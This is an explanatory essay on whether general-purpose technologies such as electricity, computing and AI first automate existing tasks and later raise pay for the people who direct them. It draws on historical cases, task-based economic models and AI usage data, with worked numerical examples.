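# Automation first, then higher pay for those who direct the technology: how general-purpose technologies change what skills earn

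## What the claim says and what it would take to test it

General-purpose technologies, such as steam power, electricity and computing, spread through most of an economy, keep improving for decades and prompt further inventions. Economists and historians who study their effects on pay have noticed a recurring pattern in which the technology first takes over work that people already know how to do and can specify exactly, and later raises the pay of people who can direct it toward new results.

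Office computing is one example of this pattern. In early 1954 the British food company J. Lyons and Co. was using LEO, which Our Computer Heritage describes as probably the world's first business computer, to calculate the wages of 1,700 bakery workers. Clerks normally took about 225 hours, and LEO did the same job in just over 40 minutes, according to The Shields Daily News' *Electronic Brain Does Work of 300* (1954). VisiCalc, the first modern electronic spreadsheet, went on sale for the Apple II personal computer in October 1979 and also displaced bookkeepers and clerks. But clients began asking their accountants what would happen if they hired more staff or charged a little less, and these "what if" questions made accountants more valuable, according to a broadcast on the radio station WFAE (2015). The United States has about 400,000 fewer accounting clerks and about 600,000 more accountants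 than in 1980, according to the BBC's *How computing's first 'killer app' changed everything*.

### Four links

The claim breaks into four statements, each of which can be true or false whatever happens to the others.

1. The early uses of the technology replace tasks that people already do.
2. The workers who did those tasks lose.
3. Pay rises for people who can direct the technology.
4. That gain lasts until enough other people learn to do the same.

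Almost every word in the list needs defining, starting with "technology". Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg gave the standard definition in *General Purpose Technologies "Engines of Growth?"*, and Jovanovic and Rousseau (2005), in *General Purpose Technologies*, turned it into three criteria. The technology should spread to most sectors (pervasiveness), get better and cheaper over time (improvement), and make it easier to invent new products and processes (innovation spawning). Jovanovic and Rousseau add that most technologies meet each criterion to some extent, so being general-purpose is a matter of degree. For instance, electricity spread more widely through American industry than computing had by the early 2000s, but the price of computing fell at least 100 times faster than the price of electricity.

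Innovation spawning is the criterion that leaves room for people to direct the technology. According to Bresnahan and Yin (2010), in *Reallocating innovative resources around growth bottlenecks*, a general-purpose technology enables innovation in the sectors that apply it. People in each industry have to work out most of the eventual uses of an electric motor or a computer.

Whether a change counts as "early" depends on when the era starts, so any test of the order of events has to fix the starting date before looking at the wages. Jovanovic and Rousseau start an era when the technology has reached one percent of the median industry, which gives 1894 for electricity and 1971 for information technology. By that measure, the LEO payroll came 17 years before the computer era began. So did General Electric's purchase of a UNIVAC computer in 1954 to automate payroll, budget analysis and inventory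 control, which the Computer History Museum's *Making UNIVAC a Business* describes. Counting from the first sale gives a quarter of a century of replacement before the spreadsheet, while counting from 1971 gives eight years.

A task is a unit of work that produces something, and a job is a bundle of tasks. In *The Labor Market Impacts of Technological Change*, the economist David Autor (2022) gives the example of writing a research paper, which includes managing a team, collecting data, forming hypotheses, calculating, drafting, proofreading and sending the result out. He then asks which of these a computer does. Automation means that a machine or program takes over a task that a person used to do. Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026) concede in *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence* that where one task ends and the next begins is partly a matter of choice. For example, LEO automated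 payroll if it counts as a single task, but only half of it if the arithmetic and the collecting of timesheets count as separate tasks.

The word "lose" causes the most trouble, because workers can lose their jobs, keep them at lower pay, or find that what they know is no longer worth much. Autor and Thompson (2025), in *Expertise*, compared two American clerical occupations with many routine tasks that computers could take over. Between 1980 and 2018, the number of bookkeepers and accounting clerks fell from 1.62 million to 1.11 million, while their average hourly pay, after inflation, rose from $13.07 to $18.17. The number of stock and inventory clerks rose from 0.54 million to 1.48 million, while their pay fell from $14.30 to $12.43. By job counts the accounting clerks lost, but by average pay the inventory clerks did. Neither comparison follows individuals, so a bookkeeper who left the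 occupation in 1985 is missing from the 2018 average. To settle whether the workers who did the tasks lost, a study would need to measure what people like that bookkeeper earned later.

Early models of wage inequality assumed that all technologies work by making some group of workers or machines more productive. *Tasks at Work* (2026) points out that in the standard versions of these models, progress favouring skilled workers always raises the real wages of less skilled workers too, even as the gap widens. The second statement on the list must therefore be false in those models. In models built from tasks, a machine can take work away from a person, so the statement can be true or false and has to be tested with data.

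### Complementing, directing and scarcity

A technology complements workers when it makes their remaining work more valuable, and making them faster doesn't guarantee that. Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson give the example of an electrician who swaps a hand tool for an electric cable stripper. The electrician finishes more installations but can earn less if the price of an installation falls far enough in response. The same product can also complement one group of workers and automate the work of another. Autor says the spreadsheet helped financial analysts run faster and deeper analyses, and quite possibly automated the work of routine bookkeepers.

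Directing a technology means choosing what to use it for, setting it up, judging its output and reorganising work around it. An accountant using a spreadsheet decides which scenarios are worth running, builds the model and notices when the answer looks wrong. Missing an error can be expensive. According to the BBC article, JP Morgan lost $6 billion partly because a spreadsheet divided a risk indicator by the sum of two numbers instead of their average, which made the risks look half their true size. Reorganising work can also be difficult. General Electric underestimated how complicated it would be to fit the UNIVAC into its appliance business, and reports of its troubles unnerved other potential buyers.

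Expertise, meaning the know-how that a particular task requires, must be both necessary and scarce to earn much, so directing a technology can be useful without being well paid. Acemoglu and colleagues compare two jobs that keep people from colliding: school crossing guards, who typically earn around $40,000 a year in the United States, and air traffic controllers, who earn about $145,000. Almost any able-bodied adult can learn to be a crossing guard in one to three days, whereas a controller needs two to four years of college-level classes and then thousands of hours of apprenticeship. A controller could therefore fill in for a crossing guard, but not the reverse.

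The reasoning behind the last of the four statements is that as more people learn to direct a technology, pay for directing it should gradually fall, even if that work remains just as useful. How long the gain lasts depends on whether the skill takes a weekend or several years to learn, and on how many people have the chance to learn it.

### Measuring the premium

A skill premium is the percentage by which workers with a given skill out-earn those without it. If W₁ is the average wage with the skill and W₀ the average wage without it, the premium is W₁/W₀ − 1. Economists usually average the logarithms of wages instead, so that a few very high earners don't dominate the average, and then convert the result back. A gap of 0.5 in average log wages gives a wage ratio of e^0.5 ≈ 1.65, which is a premium of 65 percent.

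The most common version is the college premium, which compares workers with and without a degree. Autor's series holds the mix of men and women and of years of experience constant within each group, so that a shift toward younger or female workers is not mistaken for a change in the value of a degree. The experience premium compares workers with the same schooling but different years of work, such as 5 and 25. Where records of schooling are missing, economists compare occupations instead. Katz (2025), in *Beyond the Race between Education and Technology*, uses the pay of clerks relative to production workers to extend the American record back to 1825.

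Measuring what a specific skill earns, such as running a spreadsheet in 1985, requires comparing people with similar schooling and experience who differ only in that skill. This comparison comes closest to what the claim is about, but it is also the easiest to get wrong. The first people to pick up a new tool would often have earned more anyway, so a simple comparison overstates the tool's effect on their pay.

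Degrees and years of work are rough proxies for the ability to direct a technology. Katz, a Harvard economist, finds much evidence that electrification and computerisation favoured better-educated workers. But Autor notes that most earnings inequality in the United States is among people with the same level of education. Pay for directing a new technology could therefore rise steeply among graduates, or among non-graduates, while the college premium stayed flat, as it has since 2015.

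There is a second trap in the arithmetic. A premium is a ratio, and a ratio can rise from either end:

If workers with a skill earn $30 an hour and workers without it earn $20, the skill premium is 30/20 − 1 = 50 percent. If pay without the skill then falls to $16 while pay with it stays at $30, the premium rises to 30/16 − 1 = 87.5 percent.

A rising college premium is poor evidence that pay has risen for people who direct computers, because the premium can also grow when less-educated workers' pay falls. Testing the claim requires the level of skilled workers' real wages as well as the gap. By Autor's figures, the real weekly earnings of American men in full-time, year-round work rose between 1979 and 2017 by 43 percent for those with a postgraduate degree and 12 percent for those with only a four-year degree. They fell 21 percent for men with only a high-school diploma and 25 percent for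 men without one. The ratio of four-year graduates' earnings to high-school graduates' earnings therefore grew by about 42 percent (1.12/0.79), but it would have grown by only 12 percent if high-school graduates' earnings had not fallen. Measured in logarithms, that fall accounts for about two thirds of the widening. Women's real earnings rose at every level of education, though only slightly for the least educated. Autor suspects that weaker unions, a lower real minimum wage and globalisation played a part alongside technology.

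### Two meanings of steering

Writers on technology and work also use "steering" to mean a firm, a government or a whole society choosing which technologies get built, which is quite different from what the accountant does with a spreadsheet. Korinek and Stiglitz (2026), in *Steering Technological Progress*, ask how to guide innovation so that it raises the demand for labour and creates better-paying jobs. In their model, steering helps most where social safety nets work badly. As technology reduces the value of labour, the benefit of steering grows up to a threshold and then declines, and redistribution becomes the better policy.

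The two meanings are easy to confuse because one affects the other. Acemoglu and colleagues imagine two AI tools for aircraft mechanics, a licensed trade with median pay of $79,000 in 2024. The first is a hard hat with cameras and sensors, connected to a system that gives the wearer instructions, so that "any kid with a screwdriver" could maintain a plane. The second is an assistant that analyzes the mechanic's photographs and diagnostic data and recommends tests, but leaves the decision to a trained person. If an airline bought the hard hat, its mechanics would have nothing left to direct and would presumably lose the pay they earned for directing the work. They would keep that role with the assistant, though it may also let novices compete with veterans.

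It is debatable whether anyone can sort tools this way in advance. Acemoglu and colleagues call a technology "pro-worker" if it makes human expertise more valuable by expanding what workers can do. The economist Gans, in *WTF is pro-worker AI*, shares their wish for more equal outcomes but doubts that anybody knows what the term means. His doubt applies only to the choice of what to build. Researchers can test whether workers who direct an existing tool earn more for it without agreeing on which tools deserve encouragement.

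### What would count against the claim

If pay for directing a technology rose before the technology had displaced anybody, the order would be wrong even if the rest of the claim held. A technology may also replace workers and create new kinds of work at the same time. Autor reports an analysis of the American economy in which automation and the creation of new tasks for people roughly balanced from 1950 to 1987, after which automation pulled ahead. That is closer to the reverse of the claimed order, although economy-wide totals mix old and new technologies and cannot show the course of any single one. The spreadsheet also fits the claimed order poorly, since the same program that put clerks out of work raised the value of accountants within a few years.

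A looser version of the claim is much harder to refute. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says that automation can at first reduce demand for labour in the affected tasks, and that the resulting growth may later increase demand for labour in activities that machines do not perform. More jobs for nurses or cooks would support this version, but would not be evidence that people who direct the technology earn more.

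The gains might also go entirely to the owners of machines and software. Automation lowers labour's share of income in the sectors where it happens, as Acemoglu and colleagues stress, but a falling share does not by itself mean falling pay. If output rises from 100 to 150 while labour's share drops from 60 to 50 percent, total wages still rise from 60 to 75. The claim would be damaged if real pay stayed flat for the people directing the technology while profits from it rose.

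Finally, a machine might learn to direct the technology. The electronic calculator displaced human calculators but could not do their next jobs, because it lacked people's general abilities. The *Remote Labor Index* (2025), a benchmark that measures how much remote work AI can do, contrasts this with AI, whose developers aim for those general abilities and which might therefore automate new jobs as they arise. Pay for directing would fall, as it does when more people learn the skill, so for a while the two cases could look the same in wage data. Employment data would distinguish them, because the number of people directing the technology at the lower wage rises when other people learn the skill and falls when a machine does.

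## Why the first uses of a new technology replace existing tasks

When J. Lyons and Co. put its payroll on a computer, clerks were already doing the work, so its managers knew what the machine had to produce and could check its figures against the clerks'. If a clerk's time cost $20 an hour, the 225 hours that clerks spent on the job would cost $4,500, which the company could compare with the cost of buying and running the computer.

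The value of a new use is harder to estimate than the savings from automating an existing task. In 1978, the year before the spreadsheet went on sale, probably few accounting firms had a budget for testing fifty versions of a client's hiring plan, because recalculating the plan by hand each time took too long to be worth it. A partner who bought a computer for that purpose would have had to guess how many clients would ask for the service, what they would pay and whether the answers were any good. The new use might have been worth far more than the old one, but a cautious buyer starts with the use whose savings are easy to work out.

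### Rules, examples and checks

In conventional programming a person writes out every step, so the programmer must be able to state the rules of the task. David Autor, Frank Levy and Richard Murnane argued in 2003 that computers therefore took over tasks that follow explicit rules, such as calculating and record-keeping, and left people the tasks whose rules nobody could write down. Codified knowledge is knowledge that people can set down as rules or text, while tacit knowledge is know-how they gain mainly by doing, such as how to calm an angry customer. Payroll relies almost entirely on codified knowledge, since a week's wage is hours times rate, less deductions.

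Machine learning changes which tasks are the obvious ones to automate first. A machine-learning system learns a procedure from examples, so nobody needs to write the rules. To build a system that sorts photographs of skin lesions, a developer needs many photographs, each with a correct label. The first candidates are therefore tasks with many past examples and a reliable way to score new attempts. This still favours existing tasks, perhaps more strongly than before, because people must have done a task many times to leave so many examples.

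Large language models loosen the requirement again, because a user can describe a job in a sentence without collecting any examples of it, but checking the result still matters. Anthropic (2026), which makes the AI model Claude, found in its January report *Economic primitives* that the most common task among business customers was modifying software to correct errors, accounting for about one in ten records. Programmers can check this work by running the program to see whether the error is gone.

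Users also hand over existing tasks that have no fixed specification, such as writing a blog post, for which no programmer could have written down the rules. In a June report, Anthropic (2026) rated how much Claude decided for itself on a scale from 1 to 5. Calculations and translations scored lowest, while apps, games and presentations, where many different results would do, scored highest. To get a blog post, people typically went through 13 rounds of back-and-forth in Claude's chat product but typed a single prompt in Claude Code, which carries out longer assignments with less supervision.

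### One engine, then many motors

The best-known case is the electrification of factories, which the Stanford economic historian Paul David described in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990). In a related paper, *Computer and Dynamo*, he compared computers with dynamos, or electric generators, for economists who wondered why rapid innovation was producing such slow productivity growth. Light bulbs were available by 1879, and New York and London had generating stations by 1881. Yet according to History News Network's account of David's argument, an observer in 1900 would have found little evidence that electricity was making business more efficient.

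The layout of steam-powered factories accounts for much of the delay. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) describes how a single steam engine or water wheel turned metal shafts, usually three inches thick, that hung from the ceiling and ran the length of each floor. Belts carried the motion to the machines, which had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts. Every shaft turned all day, even when few machines were in use, and a breakdown could stop a room or the whole factory. Operators filled the oilers daily and shortened the leather belts as they stretched.

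Manufacturers probably first drove machinery with electricity in 1883. In the years that followed, they usually replaced the steam engine with a motor and kept everything else. Professor F. B. Crocker of Columbia University visited a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, in 1895 and found the motors in the basement near the engines they had replaced. One motor drove 1,200 looms. Engineers could price this swap. By 1891, Devine reports, they had thoroughly compared the cost of turning a shaft by steam and by electricity. Electricity was usually cheaper for small amounts of power and steam for large ones. In 1889 electric motors supplied only a little over 15,000 of the 5.8 million horsepower that drove machinery in American manufacturing, about a quarter of one percent. By 1899 their share was about 5 percent.

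In the mid-to-late 1890s some manufacturers began to build plants with "group drive", in which one motor turned a short shaft for a cluster of machines, so they could stop a cluster they weren't using. The larger change was "unit drive", which gave each machine its own motor. Power now reached each machine by wire, so the machines no longer had to stand in rows under a ceiling shaft. According to David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, firms then built single-storey plants with lighter walls, because the building no longer had to hold up the shafting, and arranged the machines so that materials flowed from one to the next with less back-tracking. They could also alter one department without shutting down the rest.

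Electricity's share of factory power rose from just over 50 percent in 1919 to nearly 80 percent in 1929. Over the same decade, manufacturing output per combined unit of labour and capital grew by more than 5 percent a year, after about thirty years of growth below 1 percent. This growth sped up in 13 of the 14 major industry groups. Output per unit of capital had halved between 1879 and 1919, by Devine's figures, but it rose by about 50 percent over the next ten years.

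David and Wright argue that firms were slow to adopt electric motors mainly because their old plants still worked, so replacing them was unprofitable. Electricity from central power stations also did not become much cheaper in real terms until after 1914–17. David and Wright warn against crediting motors with the whole productivity surge, because in the same years mass immigration from Europe ended, labour became much more expensive and firms hired more selectively.

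The dynamo case only partly fits the claim that automation comes first. Early motors replaced an engine and the work of tending it, but machine operators went on oiling shafts and tightening belts until unit drive removed the shafts. Much of the automation of human tasks therefore came with the reorganisation, not before it.

### Steps inside a job, then the job itself

*Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) models a similar sequence for AI. In the model, production is a series of steps. A worker can do a step by hand, have AI do it and check the result (augmentation), or let AI do several steps in a row, each feeding the next, and check only the last (a chain). The unchecked steps count as automated. In the short run, the firm cannot change who does which steps or what workers earn, so it uses AI only inside existing jobs. In the long run, it can regroup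 the steps into different jobs.

If each attempt takes the worker t hours to request and check, and AI succeeds with probability q, the worker needs t/q hours on average to get a success. When AI does a chain of steps, q is the product of the steps' success rates, so a long chain fails more often but needs only one check.

A three-step insurance claim shows how this works. The skill levels and hours below come from an example in Demirer and colleagues' paper, but the insurance setting, wages and AI success rates are invented.

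| Step | Skill level | Hours by hand | Hours to hand over to a colleague |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assess the damage | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Complete the file | 1 | 2 | 0.5 |
| Write the decision letter | 2 | 2 | 0 |

Suppose each point of skill costs $10 an hour, and a worker who does several steps needs the skills for all of them and is paid for all those skills every hour. Three specialists would cost $120, $25 and $40 per claim, or $185 in total, which includes three hours the assessor spends explaining the case to the next person. One worker doing every step would need six points of skill and cost $60 an hour for five hours, or $300. The cheapest arrangement costs $180, with one worker doing the first two steps at $40 an hour, for $140, and another writing the letter at $20 an hour, for $40.

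Suppose AI gets each step right 90 percent of the time, and that requesting and checking a step takes as long as doing it by hand. AI then doesn't save time on any single step, since a two-hour step would take 2/0.9 ≈ 2.2 hours. But the first worker can have AI do the assessment and then the file, and check only the file. That takes 2/0.81 ≈ 2.5 hours instead of 3, and the cost of a claim falls from $180 to about $159. If the firm can redraw the jobs, one person at $20 an hour can have AI do all three steps and check only the last. This takes 2/0.729 ≈ 2.7 hours and costs about $55. Using AI within the old jobs therefore saves the firm $21 per claim, and combining the jobs into one saves another $104.

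Small differences in AI's quality can determine whether a firm uses it. At a success rate of 80 percent, the first worker's chain would take 3.1 hours with AI and 3 hours by hand, so a firm with fixed jobs would have no reason to use AI. Demirer and colleagues conclude that improvements in AI may change little for a while and then lead to an abrupt reorganisation of work.

However, the $55 depends on the generous assumption that checking a chain costs only as much as checking its last step. The person reading the letter would have to notice that the damage assessment was wrong, even though nobody in the redrawn job knows how to assess damage. The spreadsheet error at JP Morgan was hard to catch in the same way, because the final number looked plausible.

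Demirer and colleagues tested the model by combining lists of the tasks in American occupations with records of what people use Claude for. AI did adjacent steps more often than chance would predict. People used AI for fewer of the suitable steps when those steps were scattered through the working day. Someone preparing a lecture, for example, does the research, slides and examples in one block, whereas a tutor does similar work between a student's questions. A language model supplied the order of the steps in each occupation, which weakens the tests. They also support only the chaining part of the model, because they show where AI is used in a workflow, not whether firms redraw jobs afterwards.

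Anthropic's *Working with AI* (November 2026) draws on 66 interviews at 58 companies that use Claude. Interviewees reported few layoffs but less hiring, and said the most valuable uses often involved reorganising roles and workplaces. The companies were all Anthropic's customers, so they may have done better with AI than most. In *AI's anti-change agents*, Peck (2026) reports executives saying that most companies have bought AI tools for their workers but haven't worked out what to do next.

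Reorganising also costs money before it raises output, and this distorts measured productivity. Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson call the pattern the productivity J-curve, because measured productivity first falls and then rises. Suppose a firm has 100 workers who each make one unit a day. Ten of them spend a year redesigning the workflow, so output falls to 90 units a day and measured productivity drops by 10 percent. The new workflow is valuable, but official statistics mostly do not count it as output. When all 100 return to production and make 130 units a day, measured productivity rises by 44 percent, although the firm makes only 30 percent more than when it started.

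Demirer and colleagues cite an analysis of US Census records by McElheran and colleagues (2025), which found that adopting AI at first reduced productivity. The J-curve predicts this initial drop, followed by a rise. Buying a useless tool would also cause a drop, so only the later rise can show that a firm is on a J-curve.

### What people hand over to AI

The *Anthropic Economic Index*, a series of reports on how people use Claude, offers an unusually detailed view of the early uses of AI. Anthropic's software labels a conversation "automation" when the user gives Claude a task, such as "translate this document", and contributes little else or only passes back corrections. It labels a conversation "augmentation" when the user works on the task with Claude, asks Claude to check something or wants to learn. The figures below are for Claude.ai, the chat product.

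| Month of data | Augmentation | Automation |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | 56% | 41% |
| August 2025 | 47% | 49% |
| November 2025 | 52% | 45% |
| February 2026 | 53% | not stated |

The first three rows come from the January report, and the last from PPC Land, a trade news site. Much of the swing came from conversations in which users handed over a task with little back-and-forth. Their share rose from 27 percent in January 2025 to 39 percent in August, then fell to 32 percent in November. Anthropic suggested that new features, such as memory that lasts between conversations, may have encouraged people to collaborate more with Claude, but it still judged that the underlying trend was toward automation.

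In September 2025, Anthropic classed 77 percent of use by businesses that build Claude into their own software as automation, compared with about 50 percent of use on Claude.ai. The business share had fallen sharply by February 2026, according to Anthropic's March report, *Learning curves* (2026). PPC Land attributes the fall to a change in how workflows are classified. The June report, the latest in the series, gives no overall split.

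If replacement reliably came first, automation should have dominated at the start and then given way to augmentation. Business use roughly fits this pattern, but in the chat product, augmentation was more common than automation in the earliest data. Individual users may follow the expected order more closely. The March report found that people who had signed up at least six months earlier were much less likely than newer users to hand a task over completely, and more likely to refine the result with Claude. But early adopters differ from later ones in many ways, and the comparison leaves out people who gave up on Claude.

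The labels also measure something different from what economists call automation. If someone who cannot program asks Claude for an app in a single prompt, the conversation counts as "automation", although nobody was doing that task before. Anthropic matches conversations to O*NET, an American government list of the tasks in existing occupations. It has to file a use that belongs to no occupation under the nearest listed task, which may make existing work look more dominant than it is. In February 2026, 42 percent of Claude.ai conversations were personal and 12 percent were coursework, so most conversations replaced nobody's paid work.

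One company's logs have other limits. Computing tasks made up 35 percent of Claude.ai conversations in February 2026, and Claude's users may not resemble those of other AI systems. Coding has been moving from the chat product to more automated business channels, which can raise the augmentation share in chat even if no user changes their habits. Until the June report, each release also relied on a sample of about a week, so school holidays could shift the results.

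### First uses with nothing to replace

Some technologies were first used for something new. Wilhelm Röntgen discovered X-rays in late 1895, and within months doctors were using them to find bullets and broken bones. Surgeons had searched for bullets before by probing the wound, but nobody had been able to see a living patient's bones without cutting. The telegraph is a mixed case. It took over messages that had gone by letter and courier, and the Pony Express closed in October 1861, within days of the completion of the first telegraph line across the United States. But British railways, among its earliest customers, used it to tell the next station about a train before the train arrived, which no messenger could have done because nothing else travelled faster than the train.

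In both cases the buyers could judge the result without comparing it with an existing task. A surgeon could operate and see whether the bullet was where the X-ray plate showed it, and a station master could see whether the train came at the telegraphed time. Both also knew the consequences of a mistake. The reasoning about payroll therefore needs correcting, because buyers start where they can value and check the result, and an existing task is the most common place to do both but not the only one.

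Neither X-rays nor the telegraph spread through the economy as widely as electricity or computing, so they are weaker counterexamples to a claim about general-purpose technologies. Electric motors did spread that widely, which makes them a harder case. Wengenroth (1993) argues in *How They Won the Market* that where steam was already established, electric drives had a chance only if they could do something steam could not easily do. Early enthusiasts valued them more for reviving small businesses and craft shops than for saving money. Devine partly agrees, since clothing, textile and printing firms, which cared about cleanliness and steady speed, were the first to electrify. A printer who replaced a steam engine with a motor also got better printing.

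## What automating one task does to the pay for the rest of a job

When a machine takes over part of a job, the person who does the rest may earn more or less than before. Economists usually predict the effect with the task model, which Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo developed from 2018 onward. In the model, which Restrepo (2023) reviews in *Automation*, production is a list of tasks, each done by either people or machines.

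### Displacement and productivity

Automating another task pushes wages in two directions. It leaves people with fewer tasks, so they receive a smaller share of the value of output (the displacement effect). It also makes production cheaper, so there is more output to share (the productivity effect).

In the simplest version of the model, every task counts equally and both effects fit into one formula:

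w = (1 − I/N) × (Y/L)

Here w is the average wage, N is the number of tasks, I is the number that machines do, and Y/L is output per worker. The first bracket is labour's share of income. Automating one more task shrinks that share and raises output per worker, so the wage rises only if output per worker grows enough to offset the smaller share.

Suppose production takes ten tasks, machines do four of them, and a worker produces $100 of output an hour. Labour's share is 60 percent, so the wage is $60. If machines take over a fifth task, the share drops to 50 percent, and hourly output has to reach $120 to keep the wage at $60. A machine that raises output to $130 lifts the wage to $65, while one that raises it only to $110 cuts the wage to $55. Acemoglu and Restrepo call technologies with such small gains "so-so" innovations.

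As people have fewer tasks left, automating another one requires a larger rise in output per worker to keep pay from falling. If machines already do eight of the ten tasks, automating a ninth halves labour's share, so output per worker would have to double. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024) finds a similar path in a model where the stock of machines is also limited. In one illustration, early automation benefits workers almost exclusively, because labour is the scarce input. Total wages then peak and fall, even though output keeps growing.

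The formula leaves out one reason why firms automate. Some workers earn more than they could get elsewhere, and economists call the extra pay a rent. *Automation and Rent Dissipation* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2024) shows that firms tend to automate the tasks where rents are high, which makes the wage losses larger. Suppose a machinist earns $30 an hour but could earn only $20 in another job, and a machine can do the work for $25. The firm saves $5 an hour by buying the machine. The economy as a whole loses $5, because it spends $25 on a machine to free a worker whose time is worth $20 elsewhere, so there is no productivity gain to offset the worker's lost pay. According to a summary from MIT, where Acemoglu works, automation has often cut the earnings of workers without degrees who were paid more than others with similar qualifications, and it has raised productivity only modestly.

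### The task that is left over

The formula also assumes that the value of the tasks left to people stays fixed. In many kinds of work it changes, because one bad step can spoil the whole product. The economist Michael Kremer modeled this in 1993, naming his model after the O-ring, the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. In the model, the value of the output depends on the quality of every task multiplied together.

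Suppose a report is worth $1,000 if it is flawless and takes five steps, each of which a person does at 90 percent quality. The report is worth $1,000 × 0.9⁵, or about $590. Raising the quality of the last step to 95 percent adds about $33. If machines do the other four steps perfectly, the same improvement adds $50, so the same skill is worth about 50 percent more. The last step is now the bottleneck task, meaning the task that limits total output because nothing else can stand in for it. *Artificial Intelligence and work* (2022) quotes a 2015 passage in which Autor made the same argument, that when a machine makes some steps cheaper or more reliable, the remaining human steps gain value.

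Gans and Goldfarb (2026), in *O-Ring Automation*, add the worker's time to Kremer's model. A worker has a fixed number of hours to spread over all the tasks, so handing one to a machine leaves more time for each of the others. They call this the focus mechanism. Suppose a lawyer has six hours for three tasks, and does a task at a quality of 0.8 in two hours or 0.9 in three. Working alone, the lawyer spends two hours on each task, and output is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.51. A machine can review the documents at a quality of only 0.75, below the lawyer's own. Handing over the review still raises output to 0.75 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 0.61, because the lawyer can spend three hours on each of the other two tasks.

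Comparing machine and person one task at a time can therefore give the wrong answer. It can also miss cases where two tools are worth buying together but not separately. Suppose output would be worth $100 if every task were done perfectly, but a worker does two of the tasks at a quality of 0.5 each, so it is worth 0.5 × 0.5 × $100 = $25. A perfect machine for either task costs $30. Buying one raises the value to $50, a gain of $25 for $30. Buying both raises it to $100, a gain of $75 for $60. Demirer and colleagues also predicted sudden jumps in the use of AI, but their reason was that a chain of AI steps needs only one check.

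Gans and Goldfarb conclude that the usual measures of AI exposure, which add up the automatable tasks in a job, overstate displacement when the quality of one task affects the value of the others. In their model, partial automation can raise workers' income but isn't guaranteed to. Gans writes in *The Last Ten Per Cent*, an essay for a general audience, that the effect on pay becomes harder to predict once full automation is a credible threat, because the firm can then bargain harder even as the worker's contribution becomes more valuable.

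### Evidence for a remainder effect

Bessen, Denk and Meng (2022), in *The Remainder Effect*, put Kremer's idea into the task model and looked for evidence of it in job advertisements. Their wage formula adds a third term, the remainder effect, to the displacement and productivity effects. Automation raises the payoff to doing the remaining tasks well, so firms hire more capable people for them or pay more for effort.

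Their evidence comes from Burning Glass Technologies, a company that gathered nearly all online job advertisements in the United States. They looked for quarters between January 2014 and June 2019 in which a firm suddenly advertised for many more software developers, which they took as a sign that it was building a large system of its own. They then compared the firm's other advertisements with those of firms that had a similar jump at least six quarters later. They left out computing jobs because pay for those might have risen simply because the firm wanted programmers.

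After the investment, firms offered 9.1 percent more for cognitive work that doesn't follow a routine, such as management or analysis, with occupation, schooling and experience held constant. Pay offers rose less for routine office work and routine manual work, and did not rise significantly for manual work that is hard to routinise. Requests for most kinds of skills in the advertisements rose by 3 to 13 percent, but requests for education did not rise. The same firms posted fewer advertisements for routine manual jobs and for occupations that don't require a degree, and so were displacing some workers.

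About 81 percent of these investments involved software for automating business processes or similar tools, judging by the skills the firms asked for. Sudden hiring of engineers and technicians had no comparable effect on pay, which suggests that the software caused the effect, rather than expansion in general. But firms chose when to invest, and Bessen and colleagues could control only for the other causes they thought of, such as a tight labour market or a new chief executive. Only about 1 percent of firms made such an investment, although those firms did 77 percent of the hiring of developers.

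The figures also show what firms offered new hires. A firm that offers 9 percent more may be recruiting better analysts, as the model predicts, and its current analysts may get no raise. The finding supports the view that the remaining work becomes more valuable, but it is weaker evidence that people already doing that work share in the gain.

### How much more customers buy

In May 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, said that if AI automates 90 percent of a job, everyone will do the other 10 percent. Gans replies that lawyers might then have less legal work, so firms would need fewer of them. The outcome depends partly on the elasticity of demand, the percentage rise in sales when the price falls by one percent.

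Suppose a job takes six hours of drafting and two hours of judgment per unit, so a worker finishes one unit in an eight-hour day and sells it for $400. If a machine takes over the drafting, the worker can finish four units a day. Assume for now that the machine costs nothing and the number of workers stays the same. Customers will buy four times as many units only if the price falls, by an amount that depends on the price elasticity of demand, e. If e is the same at every price, the price changes by a factor of 4^(−1/e). Revenue is price times quantity, so revenue per worker changes by a factor of 4 × 4^(−1/e), or 4^(1 − 1/e).

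| Elasticity of demand (e) | New price of a unit | Revenue per worker per day | Change in revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $200 | $800 | doubles |
| 1 | $100 | $400 | stays the same |
| 0.5 | $25 | $100 | falls to a quarter |

In every row, the worker is four times as productive and exercises the same judgment. When demand is elastic (e above 1), lower prices lead customers to spend more in total, and the worker can earn more, but when demand is inelastic, customers spend less. People may want many more custom apps if apps become cheap, but few would file more tax returns if tax preparation became cheap.

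The test is harder to pass when the machine costs money. If the drafting costs $50 a unit, a worker facing an elasticity of 1 still brings in $400 a day but pays $200 of it for the machine. The elasticity would have to be about 1.4 for the worker to keep as much as before.

The number of workers also changes over time. If people can join or leave the trade until a day's work again brings in $400, the price of a unit settles at $100, whatever the elasticity. If e is 2, sales rise sixteenfold, and it takes four times as many workers as before to meet them. If e is 0.5, sales only double, and it takes half as many. Strong demand therefore raises pay when few outsiders can supply the judgment, and adds jobs at the old pay when many can.

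Carpena and Galle (2026) generalize this comparison in *The Labor Market Impact of Occupation-Specific Technical Change*. In their model, the effect of cheaper machines on an occupation's workers depends on two elasticities, which measure how strongly customers respond to a lower price and how easily firms can replace those workers with machines. Workers gain when the first is larger. The size of the gains and losses in pay depends on how easily people can move between occupations.

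### Whether the hard part or the easy part goes

The example assumes that drafting is the easier part of the job. If the machine took over the judgment instead, a worker would still finish more units, but anyone who can draft could do the job, and the pay for scarce judgment would disappear.

Autor and Thompson built a model on this difference. It ranks tasks by the expertise they need, and a worker can do any task up to a certain level but none above it. Workers must also do all the tasks in their occupation that machines don't do, so the hardest remaining task determines who can enter it. Automating easy tasks doesn't change the entry requirement and lets qualified workers spend more time on hard tasks, while automating the hardest task lets in people who could not do the job before. In this model, automation always increases total output but always leaves somebody worse off.

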